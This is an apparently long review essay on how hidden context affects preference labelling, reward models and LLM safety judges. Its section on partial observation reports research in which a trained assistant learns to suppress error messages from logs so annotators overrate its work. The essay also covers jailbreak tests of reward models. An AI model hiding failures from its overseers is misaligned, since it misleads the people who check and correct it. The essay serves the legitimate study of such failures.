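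Malaviya and colleagues have some evidence that context helps when one answer fits it better than the other. Evaluators without context agreed with the majority 64% to 73% of the time across all pairs. Evaluators with context agreed 79% to 82% of the time, counting only pairs in which one answer met more of the user's requirements. The paper attributes these figures to human evaluators, but they probably all come from its automated judges, because the figures without context match those reported for the automated judges to the second decimal place.

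Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out the same cancellation for features of the prompt, but argue that it is rarely complete. In their example, the ideal length of an answer depends on the task, so someone who knows the task would favour the shorter answer for a summary and the longer one for creative writing.

Because of this cancellation, the flip rates for toxicity labels can't be applied to preference data. Suppose that annotators call an answer acceptable if its score is above zero, and that A scores 1 and B scores 0.5. If context lowers both scores by 2, both labels flip but annotators still prefer A. If it lowers only A's score by 0.8, neither label flips but annotators now prefer B. Context could therefore change a larger or smaller share of preferences than of toxicity labels.

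If both answers are dangerous for a particular user, comparing them shows only which is less dangerous. For a reward model to learn that neither should be given, annotators also have to compare them with something better, such as a refusal.

Users who judge answers to their own questions have the right context, but the reward model still doesn't. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other people and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that specialised questions call for jargon. It would then favour jargon when a patient asks the same question, even though no patient expressed that preference.

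### A question about medication

Suppose someone asks an AI model how much of a medication is dangerous. The model could give a full answer with the dose, or a guarded one with general safety advice and where to get help. The annotators don't know who is asking, so 80% imagine a clinician and 20% imagine a person at risk of self-harm. The values below are invented.

| Answer | Value to a clinician | Value to a person at risk | Average, weighted 80 to 20 |
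|---|---|---|---|
| Full | +1 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Guarded | +0.5 | 0 | +0.4 |

If each annotator chooses the better answer for the person they imagine, the full answer wins 80% of the votes. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those votes gives it a reward 1.39 higher than the guarded answer's, since ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. But its average value is 1.6 lower, because clinicians gain only half a point from the full answer while people at risk lose ten. The votes record which answer each annotator preferred but not the size of these gains and losses.

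The guarded answer has the higher average value when more than 4.8% of the people asking are at risk, but it wins the vote only if more than half of annotators imagine an at-risk person asking. If the share of annotators who imagine such a person matches the real share of people at risk, the vote picks the worse answer whenever that share is between 4.8% and 50%.

The 80% holds only if annotators always choose the answer they value more. If they instead choose with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry model, those who imagine a clinician pick the full answer only 62% of the time, because they see little difference between the two answers. Those who imagine a person at risk almost never pick it, so the full answer gets 49.8% of the votes. This randomness gives some information about how strong preferences are, because people choose less consistently when little is at stake. The reward model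 in this example could therefore get worse if annotators chose more carefully.

Annotators could also score each answer on a numerical scale. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a model fitted to such scores by least squares learns their average, which would favor the guarded answer. This assumes people can score answers consistently, and the average would still reflect the mix of askers that annotators imagined. If only 2% of askers are actually at risk, the full answer is worth 0.78 on average and the guarded one 0.49, so scoring would have picked the worse answer when voting picked the better one.

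A model with information about who was asking could give clinicians the full answer and everyone else the guarded one. With the original mix, the average value would be 0.8, twice that of always giving the guarded answer.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Most requests have more than two possible answers, and votes about all of them affect how the reward model ranks any two. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out what this ranking would be when there is hidden context, which they define as anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't given to the reward model. This includes who the annotator was, what standard they applied and what situation they had in mind.

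The reward model provably ranks answers by their Borda counts if it has unlimited data, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and it can give any answer any reward. An answer's Borda count is its average share of the votes across comparisons with every answer in the pool.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. When training has found the best fit, a tiny change in one answer's reward no longer improves the predictions. This happens only when the answer's predicted share of votes equals its actual share:

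Borda count of A = average over all answers B of σ(r(A) − r(B))

The average includes A itself, which counts as a tie, so every answer is compared with the same set. The right-hand side increases with r(A), so one answer has a higher Borda count than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

The Borda count can make the ranking of two answers depend on what else is in the pool. Suppose the pool for the medication question also contains several refusals that differ only in wording, each worth 0 to a clinician and −1 to a person at risk. The full answer gets 80% of the votes against each refusal, while the guarded answer gets all of them. Leaving out ties with itself, the full answer has a Borda count of 0.8 however many refusals there are. With *k* refusals, the guarded answer has a count of

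(0.2 + k) / (1 + k)

which is 0.6 with one refusal and 0.84 with four. So once there are more than three refusals, the reward model prefers the guarded answer, even though nobody has changed their mind about anything. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which readily produce many versions of the same answer. One proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours.

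The extra answers happened to help in this case, but they can also do harm. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, 60% of people value answer A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. Answer B has a value of 3 for 90% of people and 1 for the rest, and answer C has a value of 2 for everyone. A has the highest average value, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But 90% of people prefer B to C, which gives B the highest Borda count, at 0.60 against 0.57 for A.

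Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of these votes they win. This rule would put A first in the example above. For the medication question, it would put the full answer first however many refusals were in the pool.

### When hidden context is harmless, and when nothing can fix it

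Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if hidden context changes each answer's value by an independent random amount drawn from the same distribution, with exceptions for some unusual distributions. Small differences in taste might come close to meeting this condition. The medication question doesn't, because the full answer's value varies by 11 points and the guarded answer's by half a point.

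Borda count also ranks two answers correctly if one is better in every hidden context, a case that *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) examines. Whenever the worse answer beats a third answer, the better one does too, so its Borda count is higher. But a real reward model can't set each answer's reward independently, because the same parameters determine all the rewards. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank an answer below another even if every annotator prefers it. Parameters that fit most of the other comparisons well may get that one wrong.

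In other cases, no training method could recover the average values from votes. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone. If answer B is worth 3 to half of people and −1 to the rest, its average value is 1. If B is instead worth 1 to half of people and −3 to the rest, its average value is −1. B gets half the votes in both cases, so any method that uses only the votes must rank the answers the same way and will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this example to prove that the problem exists for annotators who always choose the answer they value more, and Halpern and colleagues explain that it also exists for annotators who choose with Bradley–Terry randomness. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) extends the finding to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

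In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much value could be lost. They assume that values lie between 0 and 1, that each person makes one comparison, and that people choose more consistently the higher a number β is. For any method, the best possible average value is, in the worst case, at least about β/2 times what the method achieves. At β = 10, people choose the better of two answers 88% of the time when it is worth 0.2 more, and the worst-case factor is five. When β is large, standard preference training can do about twice as badly as this limit, or worse. These worst-case results don't show how much value is lost with a typical dataset.

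Information about how strongly people feel would help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that response times can supply it, since how long people take to choose reflects the strength of their preference. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the types of people and how common each type is. Neither method would correct a wrong assumption that all the annotators share.

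### Signs of hidden context in real data

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on an Anthropic dataset in which annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. When a reward model is trained on both sets, its input doesn't specify which standard an annotator used, so the standard is hidden context.

The team first used the original labels, but most prompts in the harmlessness set were designed to provoke harmful answers, so the reward models could infer from the prompt which standard applied. To remove this clue, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The results therefore show what happens when the standard is well hidden, and they overstate the problem in the original data.

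The reward models were then tested on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The jailbreak column shows how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one. The other column shows how often the model agreed with human annotators about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed on helpfulness |
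|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, predicts a range, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row uses the team's proposed remedy. It predicts a range of possible values for each answer instead of a single reward, and scores the answer by the low end. An answer that is very helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. This roughly halved the rate at which the model preferred harmful answers, but lowered agreement on helpfulness by two percentage points.

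The same method would choose the guarded answer to the medication question, because some annotators consider the full answer disastrous. But it can detect a hidden context only if some annotators had it in mind. If everyone had imagined a clinician, the range for the full answer would be narrow and the model would recommend it.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined how often and why annotators disagree in ordinary preference data. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset of about 10,000 and 24% in another of about 12,000, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers examined samples of these disagreements and found that the prompt had more than one reasonable reading in 20% of the cases from the first dataset and 22% from the second. For example, when a user asked the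 model to "pretend you are a postgresql server", one answer described the server and the other displayed its command line.

Multiplying these figures suggests that annotators disagreed over an unclear request in about 8% of all pairs in the first dataset and 5% in the second, though these estimates are rough because the samples were small. Another 10% of disagreements were about how much technical detail the answer contained, and the right amount often depends on who the user is. Answer length caused more disagreements than either. These figures exclude pairs for which all the annotators made the same wrong assumption.

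The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed, even if the training data included every individual vote. A language model trained with these rewards would learn to pick one reading of an unclear request, when it might do better to ask the user what they meant.

### When annotators see only part of what the AI did

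The Borda result concerns information that annotators had and the reward model lacked. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang, Foote and colleagues study the opposite case, where the annotator doesn't see everything the AI did. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and the annotator sees only a log of the results. The assistant can add a command that keeps error messages out of the log.

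If a log has no message about a program, an annotator can't tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error. Suppose that no attempt is worth 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 (because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong). If the annotator thinks there is a 30% chance of a hidden failure, the expected value of the log without a message is −1.8, so they prefer it to one with an honest error message. They would prefer the honest error message only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 83%.

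Lang and colleagues assume that annotators estimate the value of what they believe happened, then choose between two logs with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. They also assume that the same events always produce the same log. Under these assumptions, and with unlimited comparisons, a standard reward model learns how good the assistant's behaviour looks to the annotator, and training teaches the assistant to maximise that.

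If the behaviour that looks best isn't the best, the assistant must do at least one of two things. It may inflate its apparent performance, which the team calls deceptive inflation, or it may sacrifice real value to make a good impression, which they call overjustification. The proof starts from the fact that, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimates − underestimates

The behaviour that training selects looks better to the annotator than the best behaviour does, but its true value is lower. The annotator's overestimates minus their underestimates must therefore be higher for the selected behaviour. Either the annotator overestimates the assistant more (deceptive inflation), or they underestimate it less, but with a loss of true value (overjustification).

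As an example of overjustification, suppose the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. A suspicious annotator may assume the assistant skipped it. The assistant then learns to print a long report of everything it did, which the user would rather not read.

An assistant can often change what annotators see of its work, so training can teach it to exploit what they don't see. This makes partial observation potentially worse than a missing detail about the user, such as who is asking about medication, which the assistant can't change. Lang and colleagues point out that people already rate chatbot answers without seeing the web pages the chatbot read.

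Knowing exactly what annotators believe would help, but not always enough. If a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant tried to suppress errors, the annotator's choices can't show whether trying to suppress them is worse. They show only the average value of the two cases. In four small simulations, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the annotator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. The simulated annotators' beliefs were known exactly, which would not be true of real people's.

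Annotators may also judge an answer before its consequences are known. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from cases in which people misjudge what will happen after they act on an answer. It proposes simulating the consequences and letting people judge the answer in hindsight.

### Choosing a context before judging

*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes splitting the reward model's job into two steps. The model would first estimate how likely each context is, and then score the answers in each one. Answer A's overall advantage over answer B would be its average advantage across contexts, weighted by how likely each context is.

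This allows for two kinds of error. The model may misjudge the answers in a given context, or it may misjudge how likely the contexts are. Let Δ(c) be the true advantage of A in context c and p(c) the true probability of that context, and mark the model's estimates with an asterisk. The total error is then at most

Σ p(c) × |Δ(c) − Δ*(c)| + Σ |Δ*(c)| × |p(c) − p*(c)|

Pitis and colleagues derive this by writing the error as Σ p(c)Δ(c) − Σ p*(c)Δ*(c), then adding and subtracting Σ p(c)Δ*(c). This splits the error into two sums, each no larger than the sum of the absolute values of its terms.

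For the medication question, the full answer has an advantage of 0.5 for a clinician and −10 for a person at risk. Suppose the model has both figures right but estimates that 2% of users are at risk, when the true share is 20%. The first sum is then zero, and the second is 0.5 × 0.18 + 10 × 0.18 = 1.89. The true average advantage is −1.6 and the model's estimate is +0.29, so the error equals the second sum. Nearly all of it comes from underestimating the share of users at risk, for whom a mistake does the most harm.

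The bound uses average values, which standard training on votes doesn't learn, so it describes the proposed method better than it describes existing reward models. If a model can judge well once it knows the context, developers could spend money identifying the context instead of collecting more votes on ambiguous requests. Pitis and colleagues suspect that this would need less data, because a request usually has fewer relevant contexts than possible answers.

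To test and train the second step, they used GPT-4 Turbo to generate more than 20,000 examples in which the context decides the preference. Each example has a partner with the same request and answers but a context that reverses the preference. In one pair, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer discusses vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. The context is either a short criterion or a description of the situation. People who checked 100 examples of each kind agreed with the intended preference for 97% of the criteria and 95% of the situations.

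The team then trained an existing reward model on these examples and general preference data. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred answer.

| Test | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | After training, with context | GPT-4 Turbo, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| The team's situations | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% | 74.8% |
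| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% | 64.0% |
| Reward Bench | 81.8% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.1% |

Scores without context are near 50% by design, because each pair of answers appears once with each preference. The large gains on the team's own tests are partly due to the similarity between the training and test examples. The gain of about 11 points on Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built, is better evidence that the skill transfers.

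On Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers to their own requests, the training didn't help. Nobody had recorded those users' contexts, so GPT-4 guessed them from the request and the two answers. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user chose, the trained model's score rose to 90.9%, but a context written that way may reveal the user's choice. The result suggests that guessing the context was the main difficulty, though users may also vote for reasons that no description of their situation would capture.

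A user's earlier choices might provide better clues. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo invent five user profiles and choose answers as each user would. The trained model predicted 53% of those choices without a profile and 80% with the user's actual profile. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from earlier choices, the model predicted 64% after two choices and 76% after 32. Real people are probably less consistent than these simulated users.

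*MiCRo* (2025) takes a related approach, fitting several Bradley–Terry models for different groups of people and using the prompt to set each model's weight. This helps only if the prompt contains some clue about the group, and a clinician and a person at risk could ask the medication question in the same words.

Reward models may not use the right context properly even when they have it. Pitis and colleagues gave some models a context that asked for bad answers to score higher than good ones. The original reward model still preferred the usual winner in 65% of Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the trained one in 52%. In *EVALUESTEER* (2025), the best reward model got only 75% of comparisons right when given a user's values and preferred style, although that information was enough to decide every one.

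*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested reward models that receive a user's past choices as context. Reversing those choices, so that every answer the user had liked was marked as rejected, changed only 7% of a small model's predictions on one dataset and 21% on another. On the first dataset, explicitly telling the model to pay attention to the user's choices raised the figure to just 9%.

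## Do automated judges use context when they are given it?

Language models now do much of the labelling that people used to do. In the six-language Reddit collection described earlier, GPT-4o labelled more than 40 times as many comments as native speakers did. Adding a thread or a user profile to a model's input costs much less than paying people to read it. But the model may not use the added context, as with the personalised reward models whose outputs hardly changed when researchers reversed a user's choices.

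### Early classifiers

Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several toxicity classifiers on their larger set of Wikipedia comments, some with the parent comment as input and some without, and tested them all against in-context labels. They measured how often a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. BERT, a language model from Google, scored 73.5% with or without the parent comment when trained on in-context labels. Perspective rose from 79.3% to 81.9% when the team added the parent's text to the target's, but the rise wasn't statistically significant.

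This experiment was unlikely to detect a modest gain. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments with in-context labels were toxic, so each test set of 2,000 had about 30 toxic comments. The parent comment probably mattered for only a few of them, and the standard errors were as large as four percentage points.

Menini and colleagues found that classifiers did worse on in-context labels. They used F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms:

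F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

BERT's F1, averaged over abusive and harmless tweets, was 0.89 when it used the tweet alone to predict labels from annotators who saw only the tweet, and about 0.76 when it used the tweet and its thread to predict labels from annotators who saw both. It found 87% of the tweets labeled abusive in isolation and about half of those labeled abusive in context. A large gap remained when both versions had the same number of abusive tweets (0.90 against 0.78 at best).

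These figures come from two different tasks, so they don't show whether the thread helped. To test that, the team would have needed a classifier that predicted in-context labels without the thread. In-context labels are probably harder to predict with or without the thread, because they depend much less on swearing.

*Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* includes the missing comparison between models with and without the parent comment. On about 700 Reddit comments with in-context labels, adding the parent raised F1 from 0.58 to 0.61, and from 0.61 to 0.64 when the models also had extra training data. The paper describes the improvement as significant, but its tests compare every model with the simplest one, which had neither the parent nor the extra data. It doesn't mark the gain from the parent alone as significant.

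In 48% of the errors fixed by adding the parent, the target alone didn't contain enough information. The best classifier still had trouble with rhetorical questions, which accounted for 27% of the 200 remaining errors that the researchers examined. For example, it labelled one insult phrased as a question as counter-hate. Question marks were more common in counter-hate than in hate, so the classifier may have relied on punctuation rather than on who was attacking whom.

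Xenos and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results. They ran Perspective on their 10,000 news comments with and without the parent comment. The parent made no visible difference to the average error across the whole set, but it clearly reduced the error on comments whose human score had changed by at least 0.2 when annotators saw the parent. Such comments are rare in random samples, so a benefit limited to them disappears in the average. This would also explain why the parent helped on the Reddit comments, which were collected by searching for hate words and where context changed 38% of the labels.

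However, Perspective may not have used the parent as context at all. When context changed annotators' scores for a comment, the scores usually fell. Joining a harmless parent to a hostile reply might also lower Perspective's score, because the hostile words then make up less of the text. This would reduce the error even if the parent were unrelated to the reply. Xenos and colleagues tried artificial parents, but they don't report whether these reduced the error as much as the real ones. Even with the real parent, Perspective's errors were largest on the most context-sensitive comments, probably because it had learned from comments labelled without context.

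### Knowing the community

Classifiers can also use context other than the parent comment. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, collected about 20,000 Reddit comments that moderators had removed for breaking a rule they named and, for comparison, 32,000 comments that moderators had left up on the same posts. Their classifiers had to detect nine kinds of violation, from incivility to bad formatting. Some received only the comment, while others also received the earlier messages, the community's name, or both.

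The community's name improved detection of all nine kinds of violation. The earlier messages helped with rules about format and content, but made little difference for incivility and harassment. In one case, a user asked where to buy a product, then announced that they had found it and posted a link. On its own, the second comment could have broken a rule about links or a rule against advertising, but the earlier question made it look much more like an advertisement.

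The best classifier had an F1 of 0.79, which Park and colleagues describe as nearly 50% better than baselines without context. Those baselines included Perspective and a classifier trained only on incivility and hate speech. Neither could have learned most of the rules, so only part of the improvement comes from context.

The community's name also often helped the classifier predict which rule moderators would cite, not whether they would tolerate an insult. Of the 154 false alarms for harassment that the name corrected, 106 were comments that moderators had removed for incivility. For example, on a forum for the game World of Warcraft Classic, someone called another user a "stupid idiot". The classifier without the name labelled this as harassment, but the moderator had cited a rule about being civil. None of the forum's eight rules is specifically about harassment.

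Park and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict whether a comment broke a rule, given the rule's full text. Adding the earlier messages and the community's name helped these classifiers less, perhaps because the rule already contained much of the useful information.

### Explaining new terms to 13 judges

These classifiers had learned from thousands of labelled examples, whereas an LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human annotator, usually gets its instructions and context in a prompt. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 such judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built specifically for safety labelling. Newer models have since replaced several of the 13. The judges labelled requests to a chatbot as safe or unsafe under a written policy covering misinformation, self-harm, sexual content,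 child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information counted as safe on every topic except child sexual exploitation.

The study defines two properties of a judge:

context-sensitivity = share of items whose label changes when the judge receives extra information

steerability = share of items whose label changes when the judge receives a different policy

For context-sensitivity, the extra information was a short explanation of a term or event in the request. The main test used 194 English requests with slang or news from after July 2024, close to many of the judges' training cutoffs. Human annotators wrote the explanations, which helped a judge understand the request but never changed the correct label. A judge that already knew every term should therefore have a context-sensitivity of zero, so a high value isn't necessarily good.

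The explanations did help, raising F1 by an average of 0.06, or about 10%. F1 rose by 0.09 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and fell slightly for Alibaba's Qwen3. With explanations, some weaker models performed about as well as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A gain of 0.06 in F1 is fairly small in this test, where 61 of the 194 requests were unsafe. A judge that caught 38 of the unsafe requests and raised 27 false alarms would have an F1 of 0.60. If the explanations helped it catch four more and raise three fewer false alarms, they would correct a net seven labels and raise its F1 to 0.66.

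Explanations of regional terms did not consistently help automated judges on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Alloula and colleagues think that most judges could already interpret the terms. Two other results are consistent with this. The explanations changed judges' labels about twice as often on the requests with new terms, and more often when a request contained rare words.

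Explaining new meanings of common words had mixed effects. In one request, the name of the basketball player LeBron James was a euphemism for masturbation, and explaining this changed 38% of the judgments. In another, a user had noticed people online writing "learn Chinese" and asked whether everyone would soon be speaking it. The phrase was a taunt at athletes who were playing badly, but no judge changed its label after the explanation. Keeping the label was reasonable, because the question looks harmless with either meaning.

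The team also gave judges explanations that belonged to other requests. These had little effect on overall F1, which the team interprets as a sign that judges can disregard irrelevant information. But some labels did change, and corrections and new errors can offset each other in the overall score. Nvidia's safety model Nemotron changed its labels more than any other judge, whether the explanations were relevant or not.

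### Asking judges to apply a different policy

A company might want a stricter policy for a children's app than for a news archive. To test whether judges would follow such a change, Alloula and colleagues first removed the policy from the prompt. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points. The judges apparently applied much the same standard with or without the policy, but this may only be because the written policy matched what they had learned in training.

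The researchers then wrote two policies that departed from that standard. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other treated any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. Annotators had recorded the topic and severity of every request separately, so the team could work out the correct labels under each policy without collecting new judgments.

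On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed more than 15% of their labels under the new policies, but they changed about 5% on average.

Most of the judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it had nothing to do with safety. Under a policy that counted only mentions of ball sports as unsafe, most correctly labelled more than 95% of a set of conversations about sport and other everyday topics. The team then applied this policy to the multilingual requests, none of which mentioned sport, so every label should have been "safe". The Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya still got between 15% and 45% wrong. This might be desirable in a safety filter, since otherwise anyone who could edit the policy could disable the filter. But a researcher who uses such a model as an annotator will get labels that partly reflect the model developer's standard.

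The team also removed the idea of safety from the task by giving judges the same policies but having them sort requests into "category 1" and "category 2". With this neutral wording, the judges changed more than twice as many labels in response to the new policies.

A judge that changes more labels isn't always more accurate. Suppose a judge is perfectly accurate under the old policy, and a new policy should change 15 labels out of 100. If the judge ignores the new policy, it is 85% accurate. If it changes 15 labels that should have stayed the same, it has the ideal steerability but is only 70% accurate.

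The table shows accuracy with the safety wording first, then with the neutral wording. Each figure averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe items, so guessing gives 50%.

| Items | Original policy | Self-harm safe, sexual content unsafe | Any mention unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 67.2 → 68.1 | 57.5 → 68.1 | 54.1 → 55.9 |
| Multilingual requests with answers | 72.6 → 70.8 | 68.9 → 69.3 | 68.4 → 49.4 |
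| Requests with new terms | 66.4 → 67.5 | 62.5 → 64.3 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| Requests with new terms, with answers | 65.7 → 63.8 | 66.8 → 69.0 | 62.1 → 69.4 |

Under the two new policies, neutral wording raised accuracy in six of the eight comparisons. In one of the other two, it lowered accuracy by 19 points, to about chance. The judges changed more labels in that comparison, but many of the changes must have been wrong.

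Alloula and colleagues conclude that safety training gives judges a boundary that is hard to move. The ball-sports test supports this because it shows the judges could follow a new policy on another subject. The neutral wording is weaker evidence because it also replaced the severity levels with an explicit category for each case, which may have made the new policies easier to apply. But the neutral wording made little difference under the original policy, so clarity alone probably doesn't explain the change.

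Some judges were consistently easier to steer than others. GPT-5.2 was among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. The study found no reliable link between steerability, context-sensitivity and accuracy, and recommends that developers test each separately. With only 13 judges, a correlation would have to be about 0.55 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed moderate links.

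### The same advice for different users

Another experiment found a much larger effect when a judge received context. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected advice on health and personal finance from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using questions that contained no personal details. OpenAI's o3 then rated the advice's safety from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), taking into account the likelihood and severity of harm and the safeguards in the answer.

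In one set of ratings, o3 judged the advice for a generic user, and in the other it also received a profile of a particular user with 14 details, such as income, debts and health. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote the profiles to represent low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable user had several problems at once, such as a chronic illness, little money and few people to turn to.

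o3 rated the advice about 5 out of 7 ("safe") without a user profile, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. For users of medium vulnerability, the rating fell by about one point on health questions and hardly changed on financial ones. For users of low vulnerability, it stayed the same or rose slightly.

It makes sense that o3's ratings dropped when the profiles were added, since advice to skip a few meals may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone with diabetes. But nobody checked o3's ratings against those of doctors or financial advisers, so the size of the drop may be wrong. The profiles could also have lowered the ratings just by sounding alarming. The researchers could have tested this by adding a serious but irrelevant problem, such as heavy debts in a question about a sprained ankle.

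Kempermann and colleagues treat the similar pattern across three chatbots and two subjects as preliminary evidence that o3 is reliable. But o3 produced all the ratings, so if it overreacts to vulnerable users, it would do so in every comparison.

In a second experiment, the questions themselves contained one, three or five details about the user, so the chatbots could adapt their advice. For highly vulnerable users, the rating with the full profile rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without it. Choosing the details that professionals considered most relevant, rather than those that users said they would be most likely to mention, made no significant difference, and the two lists overlapped heavily.

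Part of the remaining gap may be unavoidable, because the judge had all 14 details and the chatbot had at most five. The judge could mark advice down for ignoring an illness the user had never mentioned. Such a rating can accurately measure the risk to the user, but it would be an unfair measure of how well the chatbot used the information it had.

### Facts and standards

These studies may only seem to disagree about whether LLM judges respond to context, because they changed different things. Kempermann and colleagues gave their judge new facts while asking the same question about harm throughout. Alloula and colleagues found the strongest resistance when they kept the facts fixed and changed the policy.

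Alloula and colleagues describe judging as two steps, which helps explain the difference. A judge first works out what a request is about and how serious it is, then applies a policy to decide whether it is unsafe. Explaining a slang term or disclosing that a user has diabetes affects the first step, while a new rule about sexual content affects only the second. A judge may therefore readily raise its estimate of how dangerous a situation is while still applying its own definition of "unsafe".

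In the moral dilemmas discussed earlier, language models also changed their choices when the text stated the benefits of breaking a rule.

The evidence partly supports another explanation, that judges adjust to information that calls for more caution but not to information that calls for less. The vulnerable users' profiles called for more caution, as did most of the cases in which facts had a large effect. But the judges also followed the policy that made any mention of the five topics unsafe poorly, even though it was stricter than the original.

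The distinction between facts and standards is only a plausible reading of experiments that differ in many other ways. The judge that rated financial and health advice wasn't one of the 13 in the other study, and it used a seven-point scale, which can show smaller shifts than a choice between "safe" and "unsafe". A direct test would give the same judge the same requests, once with a new fact that should change the label and once with a new policy that should, and compare the results with human labels.

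### Learning a standard from past choices

A standard can also come from examples of a user's past choices instead of a written policy. If a user always picks the more honest answer over the more helpful one, a personalised reward model should learn to do the same. The reversal test in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, mentioned earlier, checks whether it does.

The researchers kept a reversed history only if every simulated user who fitted it would prefer the opposite answer in a new comparison, and they counted only cases the model had originally got right. A model that used the choices correctly should therefore have changed its prediction every time. Across two models and three datasets, the predictions changed only 14% of the time on average.

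The models made some use of the history. On one dataset, including it raised one model's accuracy during training from 48% to 97%, but that model got only 53% of new comparisons right. The researchers suspect that it had learned shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions in the history, without learning which answers the user preferred.

The instruction to pay attention to the choices barely helped on one dataset and made results worse on another, which had four types of simulated user. On the second dataset, the share of predictions that changed fell from 21% to 8%, and accuracy fell by nearly two percentage points.

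The researchers' own method uses the history to adjust some of the model's weights before it scores new answers. Each past comparison adjusts the weights to favour the answer the user chose over the one they rejected. Reversing the choices changed 78% of the predictions. The method almost guarantees a large change, because reversing every choice exactly reverses the adjustment.

Its accuracy on new comparisons was between 61% and 75%, compared with 51% to 60% for models that received the history as text. But the smaller model's accuracy rose only from 60% to 64% with the four types of user, so a model can respond strongly to a user's choices and still be poor at predicting the next one.

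The models in this test had at most about a billion parameters, far fewer than the leading LLM judges, and all the users were simulated. Larger models may learn more from a few examples. Still, adjusting the weights worked better than putting the history in the prompt, and the Reddit classifiers had also learned their communities' rules through training. Training a judge on examples of an unusual standard may therefore work better than describing the standard in a prompt, though none of these studies compared the two in a large LLM judge.

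## When should annotators see context, and how can it be supplied?

Dataset builders have to decide how much context to show human or model annotators. Ljubešić and colleagues take the strictest view, that nobody should label hate speech outside the conversation it came from. Most dataset builders have left out the conversation, and some of their reasons are good.

### The case for isolated labels

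When annotators saw the parent of each comment in a random sample of news comments, about 95% of the yes-or-no labels stayed the same. A team that always shows the parent therefore puts most of the extra effort into comments whose labels won't change.

Some content is unacceptable whatever the reason for it. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) present safety tests from a consortium of companies and universities in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*. They note that there are almost no uses in which an AI model should justify violence or provide access to child abuse material. CASE-Bench's annotators also called every request about crimes against children unsafe in both settings.

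Annotators also cannot check most of what users say about themselves, such as "I'm a nurse." Sharing context reduces privacy, because an annotator who reads a whole thread also reads messages from people whose comments nobody is judging. The most useful details about a chatbot's user, such as illnesses and debts, are often those the user would least want a stranger to read.

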